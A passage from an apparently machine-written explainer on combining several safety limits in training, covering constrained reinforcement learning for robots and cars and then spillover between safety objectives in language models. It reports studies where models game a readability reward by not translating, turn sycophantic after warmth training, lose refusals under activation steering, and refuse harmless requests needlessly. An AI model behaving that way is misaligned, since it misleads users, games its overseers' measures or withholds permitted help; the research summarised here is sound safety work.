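A designer who set the two weights separately would do worse. Cutting collisions by 2 points takes a collision weight of 10, and cutting chuckhole hits by half a point takes a chuckhole weight of 5. Together, these weights reduce the rates to 1.55% and 4.1%, well below both limits. In this example, the extra caution raises the loss of task reward from 10 points to almost 16.

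The chuckhole limit may still be needed even when its multiplier is zero. If the car later learned to recover better from collisions, preventing them would no longer prevent as many chuckhole hits. The chuckhole rate might then climb back above 5%, and the multiplier would have to rise again. It can rise only if the designer has kept the limit and training is still running.

The multipliers are also an inefficient way to make up for a short planning horizon. If the planner doesn't predict that collisions lead to chuckhole hits, a chuckhole rate above the 5% limit still raises the chuckhole multiplier. The car then steers more carefully around chuckholes, even if avoiding collisions would be a more efficient way to meet the limit.

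### When the limits cannot all be met

Suppose no policy can get the collision rate below 2.5%. With a limit of 2% and a step size of 2, the multiplier rises by at least 1 every round. Eventually the task reward has almost no influence, and the car may make almost no progress and still exceed the limit. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) note in *Sauté RL* that the multiplier that penalises a fixed policy most is zero if the policy meets the limit and infinite if it doesn't.

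Two limits can be reasonable on their own but impossible to meet together. Suppose the collision and chuckhole rates always add up to at least 8%, and any split of that total is possible. With limits of 2% and 5%, the rates then exceed the limits by a combined total of at least one percentage point. Both multipliers keep growing indefinitely, and their step sizes determine how the hazards share the excess. With equal step sizes, the rates average 2.5% and 5.5% in the long run. If the collision multiplier has a step size four times as large, they average 2.2% and 5.8%. A designer who treats step size as a technical setting may therefore unintentionally prioritize one hazard over the other.

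A multiplier that keeps rising after its hazard's rate has stopped falling is a warning sign. The designer can train a system with no task reward to see whether it can meet the limits. If it can't, either the limits are impossible or training is failing, and a higher multiplier is unlikely to help. The designer can cap the multiplier, but once it reaches the cap, it acts as an ordinary fixed weight. The designer could also rank the limits by strict priority and loosen the lowest-ranked one first.

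### Writing the whole task as limits

In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) replaced the task reward entirely with limits when they trained a robot with six wheeled, telescopic legs to stand up from random starting poses. For example, each joint had to end within 0.001 radians of its target angle, and no leg could swing faster than 2 radians per second. The multipliers started at zero and balanced the limits during training.

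The robot stood up in simulation, while policies trained with five handwritten rewards did not reach the upright pose. The researchers do not rule out that another handwritten reward could work. The real robot, running a policy trained with all the limits, stood up from all 19 poses they tried.

To see what each limit contributed, the researchers compared versions trained with different sets of limits in simulation, with ten runs each:

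| Limits used in training | Pose score (higher is better) | Body touching the floor | Peak leg speed, radians per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final pose and falling | 0.925 | 0.5% | 3.0 |
| The same, plus body contact | 0.920 | 0.1% | 8.9 |
| The same, plus leg speed | 0.901 | 1.0% | 1.1 |
| The same, plus tilt | 0.896 | 0.6% | 1.7 |

Adding the contact limit reduced contact with the floor, but the legs swung almost three times as fast. Adding the speed limit slowed them back down, but contact rose to ten times its previous level. Ten runs are too few to estimate these changes precisely, but they show why a designer should measure every hazard that matters, including those without a limit.

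The contact limit was zero, and none of the versions met it. A multiplier with a limit of zero can never fall, because a violation rate can't be negative. Consistent with this, the multipliers for contact and leg speed, which both had limits of zero, kept rising. The multiplier for tilt, which had a small tolerance, rose until the middle of training and then fell. A limit slightly above zero would therefore let the multiplier fall once the violation rate dropped below that limit.

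Ishihara and colleagues acknowledge that limits alone may not suit a task with no natural stopping point, such as walking as fast as possible. For those tasks, they suggest combining limits with a reward.

### Why several limits are harder than one

Yao and colleagues agree that, in theory, adding up the penalties for all the limits should still lead to the best policy, but they argue that redundant and conflicting limits cause problems during training.

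Redundant limits make training too cautious. If a designer enters the same collision limit twice by mistake, both multipliers rise, so the total penalty grows twice as fast as intended and can overshoot before the collision rate falls. A limit on speed and a limit on leaving the track can have a similar effect, since slowing down helps meet both.

Conflicting limits make training unstable. If a robot has both a minimum and a maximum speed, correcting one violation can push it towards the other. Yao and colleagues found that policies could get stuck near their starting behaviour because the penalties pushed them back whenever they moved away from it.

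### Gradient shaping

Yao and colleagues' remedy, gradient shaping (GradS), reduces the number of limits that influence each update:

1. Put the limits in random order and keep the first.
2. Go through the others, keeping each one only if its gradient neither nearly matches nor strongly opposes the gradient of any limit already kept.
3. Choose one of the kept limits at random and use its gradient, including its multiplier, for the update.
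4. Multiply that gradient by the share of limits kept, such as two-thirds if two out of three remain.

They tested GradS on simulated robots that had to follow a circle or reach a goal. Some tasks had two limits that were likely to be redundant, one on high speed and one on collisions or crossing a boundary. Others added a limit on low speed, which was likely to conflict with the one on high speed.

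The table compares GradS with three alternatives on two of the circle tasks. Each figure is an average over four learning algorithms, each trained five times. The cost shown is for the limit that the robot violated most, as a multiple of that limit, so a value above 1 exceeds the limit.

| Limits used in each update | Drone, two limits: reward | Cost | Car, three limits: reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
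| All of them | 230 | 0.84 | 22 | 2.94 |
| One at random | 425 | 2.21 | 213 | 1.44 |
| The most violated | 242 | 0.84 | 5 | 2.73 |
| GradS | 367 | 0.92 | 197 | 0.72 |

Using all the limits kept the drone safe but greatly reduced its reward. With GradS, the drone got 60% more reward and stayed within the limits on average. For the car, using all the limits led to low reward and serious violations, so it had failed to learn rather than become too cautious.

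The advantage was much smaller in some tasks. With a ball-shaped robot and two limits, GradS averaged a reward of 250 and a cost of 1.10, compared with 238 and 1.03 when every update used both limits.

GradS also gives the designer no direct way to prioritize one of two conflicting limits. Each update keeps one based on a random order, so each is kept in some of the updates over the course of training. A designer who cares much more about collisions than low speed has to express this through the values chosen for the limits.

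### Objective Suppression

An ordinary multiplier applies the same weight in every situation. Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, point out that a limit on the average leaves room for dangerous behaviour in rare situations. Their method, Objective Suppression, reduces the influence of the task reward when a network predicts trouble. It multiplies the task's part of the update by

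e^(−κ × predicted violations)

where κ is a setting chosen by the designer. With κ = 3, a prediction of 0.1 violations leaves the task with 74% of its usual influence, and a prediction of 1 leaves it with 5%. The more likely a hazard is, the more its own penalty counts.

The researchers combined this with Recovery RL, an existing method in which a second policy takes over when the predicted risk is too high. In their first test, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a target without hitting obstacles or collapsing. The recovery policy needed a weight on collapsing, which was extremely hard to set. If the weight was too high, collisions surged, and if it was too low, the robot tended to collapse in front of obstacles.

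| Method | Task reward | Collisions | Collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery RL | 1,280 | 6.47 | 0.42 |
| With Objective Suppression, κ = 3 | 1,215 | 4.36 | 0.43 |
| With Objective Suppression, κ = 1 | 1,176 | 2.93 | 0.54 |

With κ = 3, collisions fell by a third and collapses hardly changed. With κ = 1, collisions fell further, but collapses rose and the robot earned less reward. The lower reward and fewer collisions are surprising because a lower κ suppresses the task less. Designers therefore can't assume that raising κ makes a system safer, and Zhou and colleagues say that its effects need more study.

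Their second test used Safe Bench, a set of simulated driving scenarios. Adding Objective Suppression to Recovery RL cut collisions from 0.24 to 0.078 and lane violations from 33 to 13. It also cut the average task reward by about a third, from 125 to 83, which the researchers describe as a small decrease. The size of this loss is uncertain because they trained each method only three times and the reward of Recovery RL varied widely. In tests on recorded driving data, the collision rate improved by 2% and harsh braking by 38% compared with Recovery RL alone.

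Objective Suppression still requires a fixed weight for each safety objective, which the method scales up or down according to the predicted risk.

### CoMOGA

Changing the multipliers while the policy is still learning can also make training unstable, because an error in the multipliers affects the policy, and vice versa. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* with CoMOGA, a method that doesn't carry multipliers over from one update to the next.

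At each update, CoMOGA searches for the smallest change to the policy's parameters that should improve every task objective by a required amount and keep every safety cost within its limit. The user's preferences determine how much each task objective has to improve. If the current policy breaks a safety limit, CoMOGA leaves out the task objectives and updates the policy only to restore safety. If no change satisfies all the conditions, CoMOGA skips the update.

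Kim and colleagues tested CoMOGA on six tasks with safety limits. In two, a two-legged or four-legged robot had to follow speed commands while saving energy, with limits on its balance, body height and the timing of its steps. In the other four, one or two robots had to reach goals without hitting obstacles. CoMOGA met the limits in all six. It also scored highest for the range and quality of the trade-offs it offered between task objectives, although other methods came close in two tasks. On six tasks without limits, it scored highest in three.

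The most relevant test replaced CoMOGA's way of handling limits with ordinary multipliers and changed nothing else. The robots' safety costs then became unstable, which supports the view that the multipliers caused the instability, at least for walking robots.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that CoMOGA may miss some useful trade-offs because it never lets a task objective get worse in an update. It also avoids conflicts only between task objectives, so if two safety limits contradict each other, the designer still has to decide which one to loosen.

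### A task that fixed weights cannot specify

Even with perfect training, the final multipliers may not identify the right policy. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show this in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that moves between a central region and two outer regions. From the centre, it must move to an outer region. From an outer region, it can stay or return to the centre. It must spend at least a third of its time in each outer region and as much of the remaining time as possible in the centre.

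The solution is to toss a coin at every step, which gives each region a third of the time. To try to produce this with weights, the designer could give 1 point for each step in the centre and choose a weight for each outer region:

| Weights on the outer regions | Best behaviour |
|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Return to the centre every second step |
| At least one above 1 | Stay in the outer region with the larger weight |
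| Both exactly 1 | Anything, because every policy scores the same |

In the first case, the agent spends half its time in the centre, so it spends at most a quarter of its time in at least one outer region. In the second, it never returns to the centre. The coin-tossing policy is among the best only when both weights are exactly 1, and then every other policy is equally good. No choice of weights makes it the only best policy, just as no weights could select an even mixture of the two extreme driving policies earlier.

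Adjusting the multipliers during training doesn't solve this. When the agent neglects the first outer region, that region's multiplier rises above 1. The agent then moves there and stays until the multiplier falls below 1. Over a long period, the agent spends the right share of its time in each region, but no single policy does. If the designer stops training and releases the latest policy, the agent might stay in one region forever.

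### Keeping the multipliers after training

To remedy this, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give the policy the current multipliers as an input. During training, the policy learns to act under many different multiplier values. After training, the program keeps updating the multipliers as the agent acts, and the agent changes its behaviour in response. The multipliers record how far the agent has fallen behind on each requirement.

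They prove that the agent then meets every requirement in the long run with probability 1, and that its average reward comes close to the best possible. A smaller step size reduces the possible gap between the two rewards. The proof assumes that some policy can meet all the requirements by some margin, and that training has found the best policy for every set of multipliers.

In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. The harder requirements had higher multipliers, as expected.

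This approach suits a patrol robot better than a car. If a car goes a long time without a collision, its collision multiplier falls and it takes more risks. The multiplier rises and the car becomes careful again only after several collisions, even though the average rate stays within the limit. A multiplier can't go below zero, which limits how much credit the car can build up for good driving, but that may not be enough protection against a serious hazard.

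Sootla and colleagues argue that the policy should instead receive its remaining safety budget as an input. Suppose a car may spend at most five steps on the grass in a run. It starts with a budget of five and loses one for each step on the grass, so the policy can take fewer risks as the budget runs out. Once the budget is used up, every further step carries a very large penalty. In theory, an infinite penalty would keep every run within the budget, provided some policy can do so, whereas an ordinary limit applies only to the average across runs. In practice the penalty is large but finite, so the method can only approximate that guarantee. The same policy can also work with different budgets, because the budget only sets the starting value of the input.

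### Searching for the weights

The multiplier update needs a measured violation rate for each weight it adjusts. Justification weights are harder to adjust this way because they affect the driving only through the reward model and the planner. Kazantzidis and colleagues did not test any method of learning these weights.

One option is to search for good weights with an evolution strategy. The program trains a reward model for each of, say, 20 sets of weights, tests the resulting cars and keeps the best few sets. It makes small random changes to these to produce the next 20, and repeats. The method doesn't require knowing how a weight affects a violation rate, and it can change several weights at once. If chuckhole hits mostly follow collisions, the search could settle on a higher collision weight, which would reduce both.

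Kim and colleagues describe two methods from 2020 that evolve a population of policies. Both methods improve each policy using a weighted sum, then produce a new generation. A search for justification weights would instead evolve the weights used to train the policies.

An outer search would take a lot of computation. Ten generations of 20 sets of weights would mean training 200 reward models, and testing each for 100 runs would take 20,000 runs. With DROPJ, every set of weights can at least reuse the same recorded answers and simulator.

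The search also tends to select lucky results. Suppose all 20 cars in a generation really hit 5% of chuckholes, and the designer tests each on 100 chuckholes. The best one will typically appear to hit only 1% or 2%. The winning weights therefore still have to pass the acceptance test.

Most importantly, the program needs a rule for deciding which car is best. That rule needs its own weights if it adds up collisions, chuckhole hits and lost progress, or limits if it picks the fastest car that stays within them.

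### Choosing the limits

With limits, the designer therefore makes the value judgement when setting the thresholds rather than the weights. A designer who allows 2% collisions and 5% chuckhole hits has decided how much risk is acceptable and that doing better than a limit gets no extra credit.

The final multipliers can help the designer check these decisions. Suppose the car passes equal numbers of cars and chuckholes, and the multipliers settle at 10 for collisions and 20 for chuckhole hits. Near the limits, training then gives up twice as much task reward to avoid a chuckhole hit as to avoid a collision. If the designer considers a collision 2.5 times as harmful as a chuckhole hit (the earlier example used direct harms of 10 and 4), the limits don't match that view. Loosening the chuckhole limit or tightening the collision limit would bring them closer to it.

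## Spillover between safety objectives in language-model training

A language model has several safety objectives. It should refuse to help with serious harm, tell the truth, protect private information, treat groups of people fairly and answer harmless requests. Developers usually measure violation rates per response, such as the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer or the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. They then have to combine these objectives in training, as a car designer has to combine several safety objectives in one design.

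### How developers combine the scores

Developers who train a single reward model on general human preferences weight the objectives only implicitly, through the comparisons people make. Later methods separate the objectives. In Safe RLHF (2024), Dai and colleagues had people compare responses for helpfulness and for harmlessness separately, trained one model on each set of comparisons, and used a multiplier to enforce a limit on harm. In the same year, OpenAI researchers described rule-based rewards, in which a language model checks whether short statements about each response are true, such as that it contains an apology or judges the user. Training adds a weighted sum of the results to an ordinary reward model's score.

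OpenAI has since disclosed a different rule, which it used in training GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give each response to a safety-related prompt a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation of the content policy has a safety score of 0, and a minor one falls in between. The reward is the product:

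reward = h × s

A response can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by offering safe alternatives. The table compares the product with a weighted sum for four invented responses to a risky request.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Helpfulness + 0.5 × safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Detailed answer with a minor violation | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 1.3 |
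| General advice within the policy | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.1 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.6 |

With this weighted sum, the dangerous instructions score higher than the refusal. With the product, they score nothing, however helpful they are.

The product has no explicit weights, but it still sets a trade-off between helpfulness and safety. A small improvement in safety raises the reward by h times that improvement, so safety counts most in responses that are otherwise helpful. The product also doesn't give safety strict priority, since the answer with a minor violation scores higher than the advice that follows the policy. A developer could change that by squaring the safety score, which makes the exponent act as a weight. The answer's reward would then fall to 0.58, while the advice's would stay at 0.60.

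Adding a constant to every helpfulness score could change the ranking, though doubling every score would not. If the developer added 1 to each, the answer with a minor violation would score 1.52 and the general advice 1.60.

Yuan and colleagues compared this approach with training a model either to comply fully or to refuse. They trained two models with the same architecture, amount of safety training and other data, then tested them on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use. The new approach improved safety on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and kept it about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. It also made the safe responses more helpful.

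The experiment can't show how much the multiplication contributed, because the new approach also changed the example answers that the model learned from before reinforcement learning. The helpfulness averages cover only safe responses, so the two models' averages may come from somewhat different prompts. Yuan and colleagues found similar patterns when they compared OpenAI's released models o3 and GPT-5, but those models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence about the reward rule's effect.

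### How the spread of a score affects its influence

Many developers now train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, and the training program scores each one. A response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The advantage determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that response.

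With several objectives, the simplest approach is to add up the scores before this step. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that scores with a larger spread then have more influence. If the scores are uncorrelated and the groups are large, the correlation between one score and the advantage is

(spread of that score) / (spread of the total)

Suppose harmlessness and helpfulness have equal weights, but their scores are uncorrelated and have spreads of 0.1 and 1. The total has a spread of √(0.1² + 1²), or about 1.005. The harmlessness score's correlation with the total is 0.0995 and the helpfulness score's is 0.995, a ratio of 1 to 10. The developer would have to multiply the harmlessness weight by 10 to give the two scores equal influence.

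The spread also changes during training. If a safety score is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, its spread is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the violation rate. The spread is 0.5 when half the responses are unsafe and about 0.1 when 1% are. A safety score can therefore lose most of its influence as the model improves, even if its weight stays the same.

MO-GRPO normalises each score separately before adding them:

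advantage = (harmlessness − its group average) / (its group spread) + (helpfulness − its group average) / (its group spread)

Uncorrelated scores then have equal influence, whatever their original units. The developer can still multiply either term by a weight.

Separate normalisation is useful when the units are arbitrary, as they are for most reward models, but harmful when the units are meaningful. Adding the scores before normalising preserves the developer's chosen trade-off within each group, so one point of harmlessness still offsets one point of helpfulness. Normalising them separately makes the trade-off vary by group. For example, if two responses to one prompt have safety scores of 0 and 1, and two responses to another have 0.98 and 0.99, both pairs have the same scores after separate normalisation. A trivial difference in safety then counts as much as a severe violation.

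Ichihara and colleagues tested the methods on English-to-Japanese translation, with separate scores for accuracy and readability. The table shows the results for a small version of Llama, Meta's openly available model. The last column shows how often GPT-4o-mini rated the trained model's translation better than the original model's.

| Training | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
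| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

With ordinary GRPO, the model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese. In one example, it rewrote an English sentence in simpler English instead of translating it, and earned a readability score of 0.99. Readability competes with translation accuracy here because easy words can lose part of the meaning, and training favored readability because its scores had a larger spread.

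Spread in a reward can also come from noise. In a simpler test, an agent chose among 50 actions and received three rewards whose noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned slowly or failed on the two less noisy rewards, although they gave more reliable information about which actions were good. A safety grader that gives erratic scores could likewise influence training more than a consistent one.

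### When a lower weight makes little difference

Adding scores before normalising can also hide differences between responses. Suppose two responses are scored on two requirements, with one point for each requirement met. If the first meets neither and the second meets one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the second meets both, the advantages are the same. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a method from NVIDIA, normalises each score separately, as MO-GRPO does, and then rescales the totals across the whole training batch. When the second response meets both requirements, the advantages before rescaling are −1.41 and 1.41, so meeting both counts for more than meeting one.

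Liu and colleagues tried leaving out the division by the spread on a task where a model had to call software tools in a required format. The model learned to choose tools but never produced the correct format in the final test. A model of the same size trained with GDPO used the correct format 81% of the time.

The researchers also varied the weights directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems within 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words), with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within the limit. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and tried length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and the share rose clearly only at 0.25.

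Liu and colleagues explain that the model learns the easier objective first. It reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while correctness fell and then recovered. The explanation is consistent with competition between the two objectives, since hard problems often need long answers, but the temporary drop in correctness suggests that the order of learning also mattered. The own-rate guarantee doesn't strictly apply to these runs, because normalisation changes the size of each reward from prompt to prompt.

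As an alternative to a lower weight, the researchers gave the length reward only to correct answers:

| Method | Length reward | Correct on AIME | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | For any short answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO | For correct short answers | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | For any short answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO | For correct short answers | 57.7% | 12.3% |

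The condition improved accuracy but also led to more long answers. It made the effect of the weights more predictable, because with the condition in place, lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long answers.

Liu and colleagues did not test a safety objective, but a developer could apply the same condition to safety by rewarding helpfulness only when a response is safe. OpenAI's method of multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores does this if the safety score is always 0 or 1.

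### RACO: correcting conflicts between gradients

In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested different weights on harmlessness and helpfulness. Their method, RACO, builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons between responses without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response by how much more likely the model has become to write it since training began, then applies the Bradley–Terry formula to these scores.

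For each objective, RACO uses one set of comparison labels and one loss. At each step, it computes the gradient of every loss and sums them using the developer's weights. It then adds a correction that favours objectives the weighted step would neglect. A setting c fixes the correction's size relative to the weighted step.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the helpfulness gradient is (1, 0), the harmlessness gradient is (−0.5, 1), and the objectives are weighted 0.8 and 0.2, respectively. The weighted gradient is (0.7, 0.2). A small step against it improves helpfulness at a rate of 0.7 but worsens harmlessness at a rate of 0.15. With c = 0.4, RACO's correction changes the gradient to about (0.57, 0.46). Helpfulness then improves at a rate of 0.57 and harmlessness at about 0.18.

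The correction can go too far, so RACO limits the correction's coefficient for each objective to that objective's weight. Suppose the coefficients were 0.1 for helpfulness and 0.9 for harmlessness, and the weights were 0.8 and 0.2. RACO would cut the harmlessness coefficient from 0.9 to 0.2, and the correction would then favour harmlessness by 2 to 1 instead of 9 to 1.

Chen and colleagues prove that any point where training with the correction settles is a critical point of the ordinary weighted loss, meaning that the loss has zero gradient there. Ordinary weighted training is also meant to reach such a point, but RACO may reach a better one or make more progress in a limited number of steps. The proof assumes exact gradients, whereas the experiments estimate them from small batches of data.

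For the safety tests, the researchers used BeaverTails, a dataset in which people compared responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained four models from Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families, each with about 4 billion parameters. Two had already been trained to follow instructions, and two were base models without that training. GPT-5.1 compared RACO's responses with those from two rival methods, ordinary weighted DPO and the adaptive method AMoPO, on both objectives, giving priority to harmlessness. Each table cell shows RACO's lower and higher win rate against the two rivals.

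| Model | Helpfulness weight 0.5 | Helpfulness weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, instruction-trained | 50.6%, 59.0% | 53.0%, 66.3% |
| Qwen, base | 49.4%, 64.5% | 53.6%, 54.2% |
| Gemma, instruction-trained | 47.0%, 48.8% | 54.8%, 63.9% |
| Gemma, base | 59.0%, 71.1% | 70.5%, 76.5% |

At a helpfulness weight of 0.2, the results were more mixed and included win rates of 79% and 43%. When harmlessness had most of the weight, RACO was considerably more helpful than its rivals but slightly less harmless, which counted against it with a judge that put harmlessness first.

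Apart from rounding, all the win rates are multiples of 1/166, so each one probably comes from about 166 judgements. If those judgements are independent, a win rate must exceed about 58% to differ clearly from an even result, and half of those in the table do. The researchers also chose c separately for different models, with values from 0.4 to 0.8, which may have helped RACO.

These experiments give the clearest evidence of competition because it is directly visible in the labels. In a related test on summaries, the labels for quality and brevity conflicted in 60% of the comparisons, where the higher-quality summary was the longer one. With unequal weights, the rival methods generally improved the favoured objective but worsened the other, while RACO improved both. Part of that spillover was therefore avoidable, so a developer who sees one objective get worse after a change of weight can't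 assume that the loss was necessary to improve the other.

### Does more truthfulness weaken refusal?

Much of the evidence on spillover comes from experiments that change the training data or the model's internal activity, but not the weights on the objectives. Such experiments can show that two objectives are linked, but not how much a given change in weight would affect either one.

An early study, *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024), measures toxicity, stereotypes, ethics, truthfulness and privacy in models trained on general human preferences. It reports that this training often made a model worse on some of these measures. The training data had no separate label for each objective, so the experiment can't show whether improving one objective harmed another.

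Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, studied truthfulness and safety together. They trained a small addition to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on questions paired with false answers, and used it to find a direction in the model's internal activity associated with falsehood. They then shifted the activity in the opposite direction by increasing amounts. At each strength, they measured the model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and counted its unsafe answers to harmful requests from two standard tests, AdvBench and StrongReject.

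| Push away from falsehood | TruthfulQA accuracy | Unsafe answers, AdvBench | Unsafe answers, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

The link is strongly nonlinear. A push of 2 had little effect on either objective, but increasing it to 3 raised accuracy by less than 5 points and increased unsafe answers more than tenfold.

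Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information between words. They found that some heads contribute to both false answers and refusals. Disabling 20 of these shared heads made the model refuse far fewer harmful requests. This supports an explanation based on shared components, but the objectives may also compete, because training a model to give correct information may make it more willing to answer when it should refuse.

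A second experiment tests the shared-learning effect more directly. When the researchers trained the same model on harmless common-sense questions, its refusals weakened. They then repeated the training but removed the part of each update that would change features associated with refusal. The table compares this method with two ordinary forms of training, one that updates the whole model and one that trains a small set of added parameters (LoRA).

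| Training on harmless questions | Unsafe answers, AdvBench | Unsafe answers, StrongReject | TruthfulQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77% | 0.32% | 34.8 |
| Whole model | 9.23% | 9.90% | 34.6 |
| LoRA | 2.88% | 0.96% | 33.2 |
| Refusal features protected | 0.58% | 0.00% | 36.5 |

Protecting the refusal features prevented the loss, as we would expect from a shared-learning effect. The protected version also used 200 harmful prompts that ordinary training did not. Those prompts alone are unlikely to explain the result, because two rival methods that used them gave more unsafe answers, one of them on as many as 14% of AdvBench prompts. But the difference from LoRA is small in absolute terms, with about 3 unsafe answers instead of 14 on AdvBench's 500 prompts.

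In their second experiment, Mahmoud and colleagues found that ordinary training weakened the model's refusals without also making it more truthful, so a trade-off between the two does not explain the result. The weaker refusals were a side effect of training in general, and a developer could avoid most of this effect with little loss of performance on the task.

### Needless refusal

Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones do not have to conflict, because a model that could always tell the two kinds of request apart could do both perfectly. When training on harmful requests makes a model refuse harmless ones, it has probably learned to react to features that both kinds share.

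*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracts phrases and other cues that a model has learned to associate with refusal, and finds that the model refuses harmless requests more often the closer they are in meaning to these cues. Adding harmless training examples that resemble the cues substantially reduced needless refusals while keeping a strong defence against attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. This fits a shared-learning effect. It also suggests that adding such examples can achieve what changing the weights can't, since a lower weight on harmlessness would also weaken what the model learns about refusing harmful requests.

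Simpler remedies can have that drawback too. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) compares three that don't require access to the model's parameters, such as telling the model to ignore a word that tends to trigger a refusal. In tests on four Llama models, all three increased compliance with both safe and unsafe requests.

Some competition remains in dual-use cases. A locksmith and a burglar might send the same question, and no amount of training lets the model tell from the question alone which of them is asking. It has to give both the same kind of answer, so the developer has to decide how much risk to accept.

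### Warmth and accuracy

Developers also train models to be friendly. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote the answers in real conversations to sound warmer while trying to keep their content. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

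On average, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap grew to 11 points when users stated a false belief, and to almost 12 when they expressed sadness. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed.

To test whether training itself caused the warm models' higher error rates, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The warm models made more errors than the cold ones in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of them.

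Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) challenged this explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, using a different control. They collected about ten times as many conversations and trained one version of each model on the original answers and another on warm rewrites. The table shows the change in each score from before training, in percentage points. Higher scores are better on every measure. MASK tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

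| Test | Llama: original answers | Llama: warm | Qwen: original answers | Qwen: warm | DeepSeek: original answers | DeepSeek: warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| MASK | −16 | −8 | +32 | +34 | −26 | −11 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| MedQA (medicine) | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |

The warm version did better than the version trained on the original answers in seven of the twelve comparisons, worse in four and the same in one. Shi and colleagues conclude that much of the damage comes from a mismatch between the training conversations and the tests.

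The two studies used different controls. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a warm and a cold rewrite of the same answers, so their result shows the effect of changing the style from cold to warm. Shi and colleagues compared rewritten answers with unrewritten ones. If rewriting also improved the answers in other ways, it could have hidden a harmful effect of warmth.

A second experiment by Shi and colleagues makes it easier to isolate the tone. They chose about 4,800 prompts that resembled the tests and had GPT-4o write two sets of answers. One set was warm throughout, while the other matched the tone to the subject, such as a firm tone for users with false beliefs and a warm one for emotional support. These are the MASK scores:

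| Model | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone matched to subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 68% | 55% | 62% |

All three models were less honest under pressure when the training answers were always warm. With 125 questions, the 7-point gap for DeepSeek could easily be chance, but the 29-point gap for Qwen is very unlikely to be. On TruthfulQA, the warm versions scored the same as the others or slightly better, so uniform warmth seems to affect honesty under pressure more than factual accuracy.

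That pattern suggests competition. When a user insists on something false, a reply can't both agree and correct the mistake, and agreeing may seem warmer. The higher error rates that Ibrahim and colleagues found for sad users with false beliefs also fit this explanation. Competition explains less about errors on ordinary medical questions, where a friendly answer can be as accurate as a cold one. A shared-learning effect or the mismatch in the data is a more likely cause of those errors.

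The warm training answers may have been less accurate. A language model asked to write warmly might soften or omit a correction, and a model trained on its answers would learn to do the same. To test this, researchers could check the facts in both sets of answers and remove every pair that differs in more than tone. If the gap remained after retraining on the remaining pairs, they could rule out this explanation.

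### Carry-over within a conversation

Spillover is harder to find in these experiments because most of them score one response at a time. In a longer conversation, one violation can lead to another because the model reads its earlier replies before writing a new one. For example, a model might agree with a user that a chest pain is only stress, then later advise against seeing a doctor because it has already accepted that the pain is harmless.

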